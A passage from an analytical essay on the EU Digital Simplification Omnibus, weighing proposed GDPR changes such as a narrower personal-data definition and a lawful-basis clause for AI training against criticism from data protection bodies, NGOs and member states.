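In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the changes to breach reports and impact assessments and asked for a clearer limit on the exception for leftover sensitive data, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Their main objection was to the new definition of personal data. White reports that the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

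The definition creates a practical difficulty as well as a legal one. If the same file is personal data for one company and not for another, an authority has to investigate what each company can do with it before it knows whether the GDPR applies. Germany argued in March that the GDPR's main text should reflect the Court of Justice's ruling in the SRB case, which accepted that coded data may not be personal for every recipient. Article 25a largely meets that request without changing the definition for everyone, and it prevents companies from avoiding the GDPR by outsourcing.

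noyb's case against the AI clause is that companies could train on the data of people who never used their services, including posts written decades ago. It expects the largest American companies to gain most, because they hold the most data and have the most capital. That is plausible. But noyb also describes the clause as making AI processing automatically lawful, which is hard to reconcile with Cornelißen's account that the balancing test remains. ETUCE similarly fears that companies could use school data far beyond its original purpose. A lawful basis alone does not permit that, because the GDPR's limits on new purposes apply separately.

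A better argument is that a special rule for operating AI will cover a growing share of all data processing as AI becomes part of ordinary office software. An insurer that sorted claims with a language model could rely on that rule, while a competitor using an older statistical program could not, even if the older program was less intrusive. Latvia raised the general point about technological neutrality in comments to the Council of the EU (2026). Spain wanted companies to still have to justify any use of real data for training.

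EDRi's position has changed with the drafts. It praised the Council's early deletions but warned in *The Digital Omnibus* that dangerous risks remained. The October text restored a deleted proposal on AI and part of another on pseudonymised data.

### Is the text the problem?

Some critics think the wording of the GDPR matters less than how authorities apply it. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon argues that companies invest where they can understand the rules and predict enforcement, and that most of the Commission's provisions would work against its own aims. The enforcement record supports him. Article 88bis would not settle which authority may decide a case like Italy's against OpenAI, or lead authorities to investigate more of the breaches organisations report.

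However, changing the text can make enforcement more predictable. A single list of high-risk processing would remove a common source of disagreement between authorities. The April draft would also have stopped national authorities from issuing their own guidelines on matters the EDPB had already covered. These changes have drawn less opposition than the AI clause and would help organisations that use models at least as much as companies that train them.

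Nobody has published a good estimate of what any of these changes would achieve. The Commission proposed the package without an impact assessment, and a significant number of governments complained about this, according to the Council's June note. The promised €5 billion covers the whole package, so Parliament cannot tell from it what the AI clause would save businesses or what people would lose in exchange.
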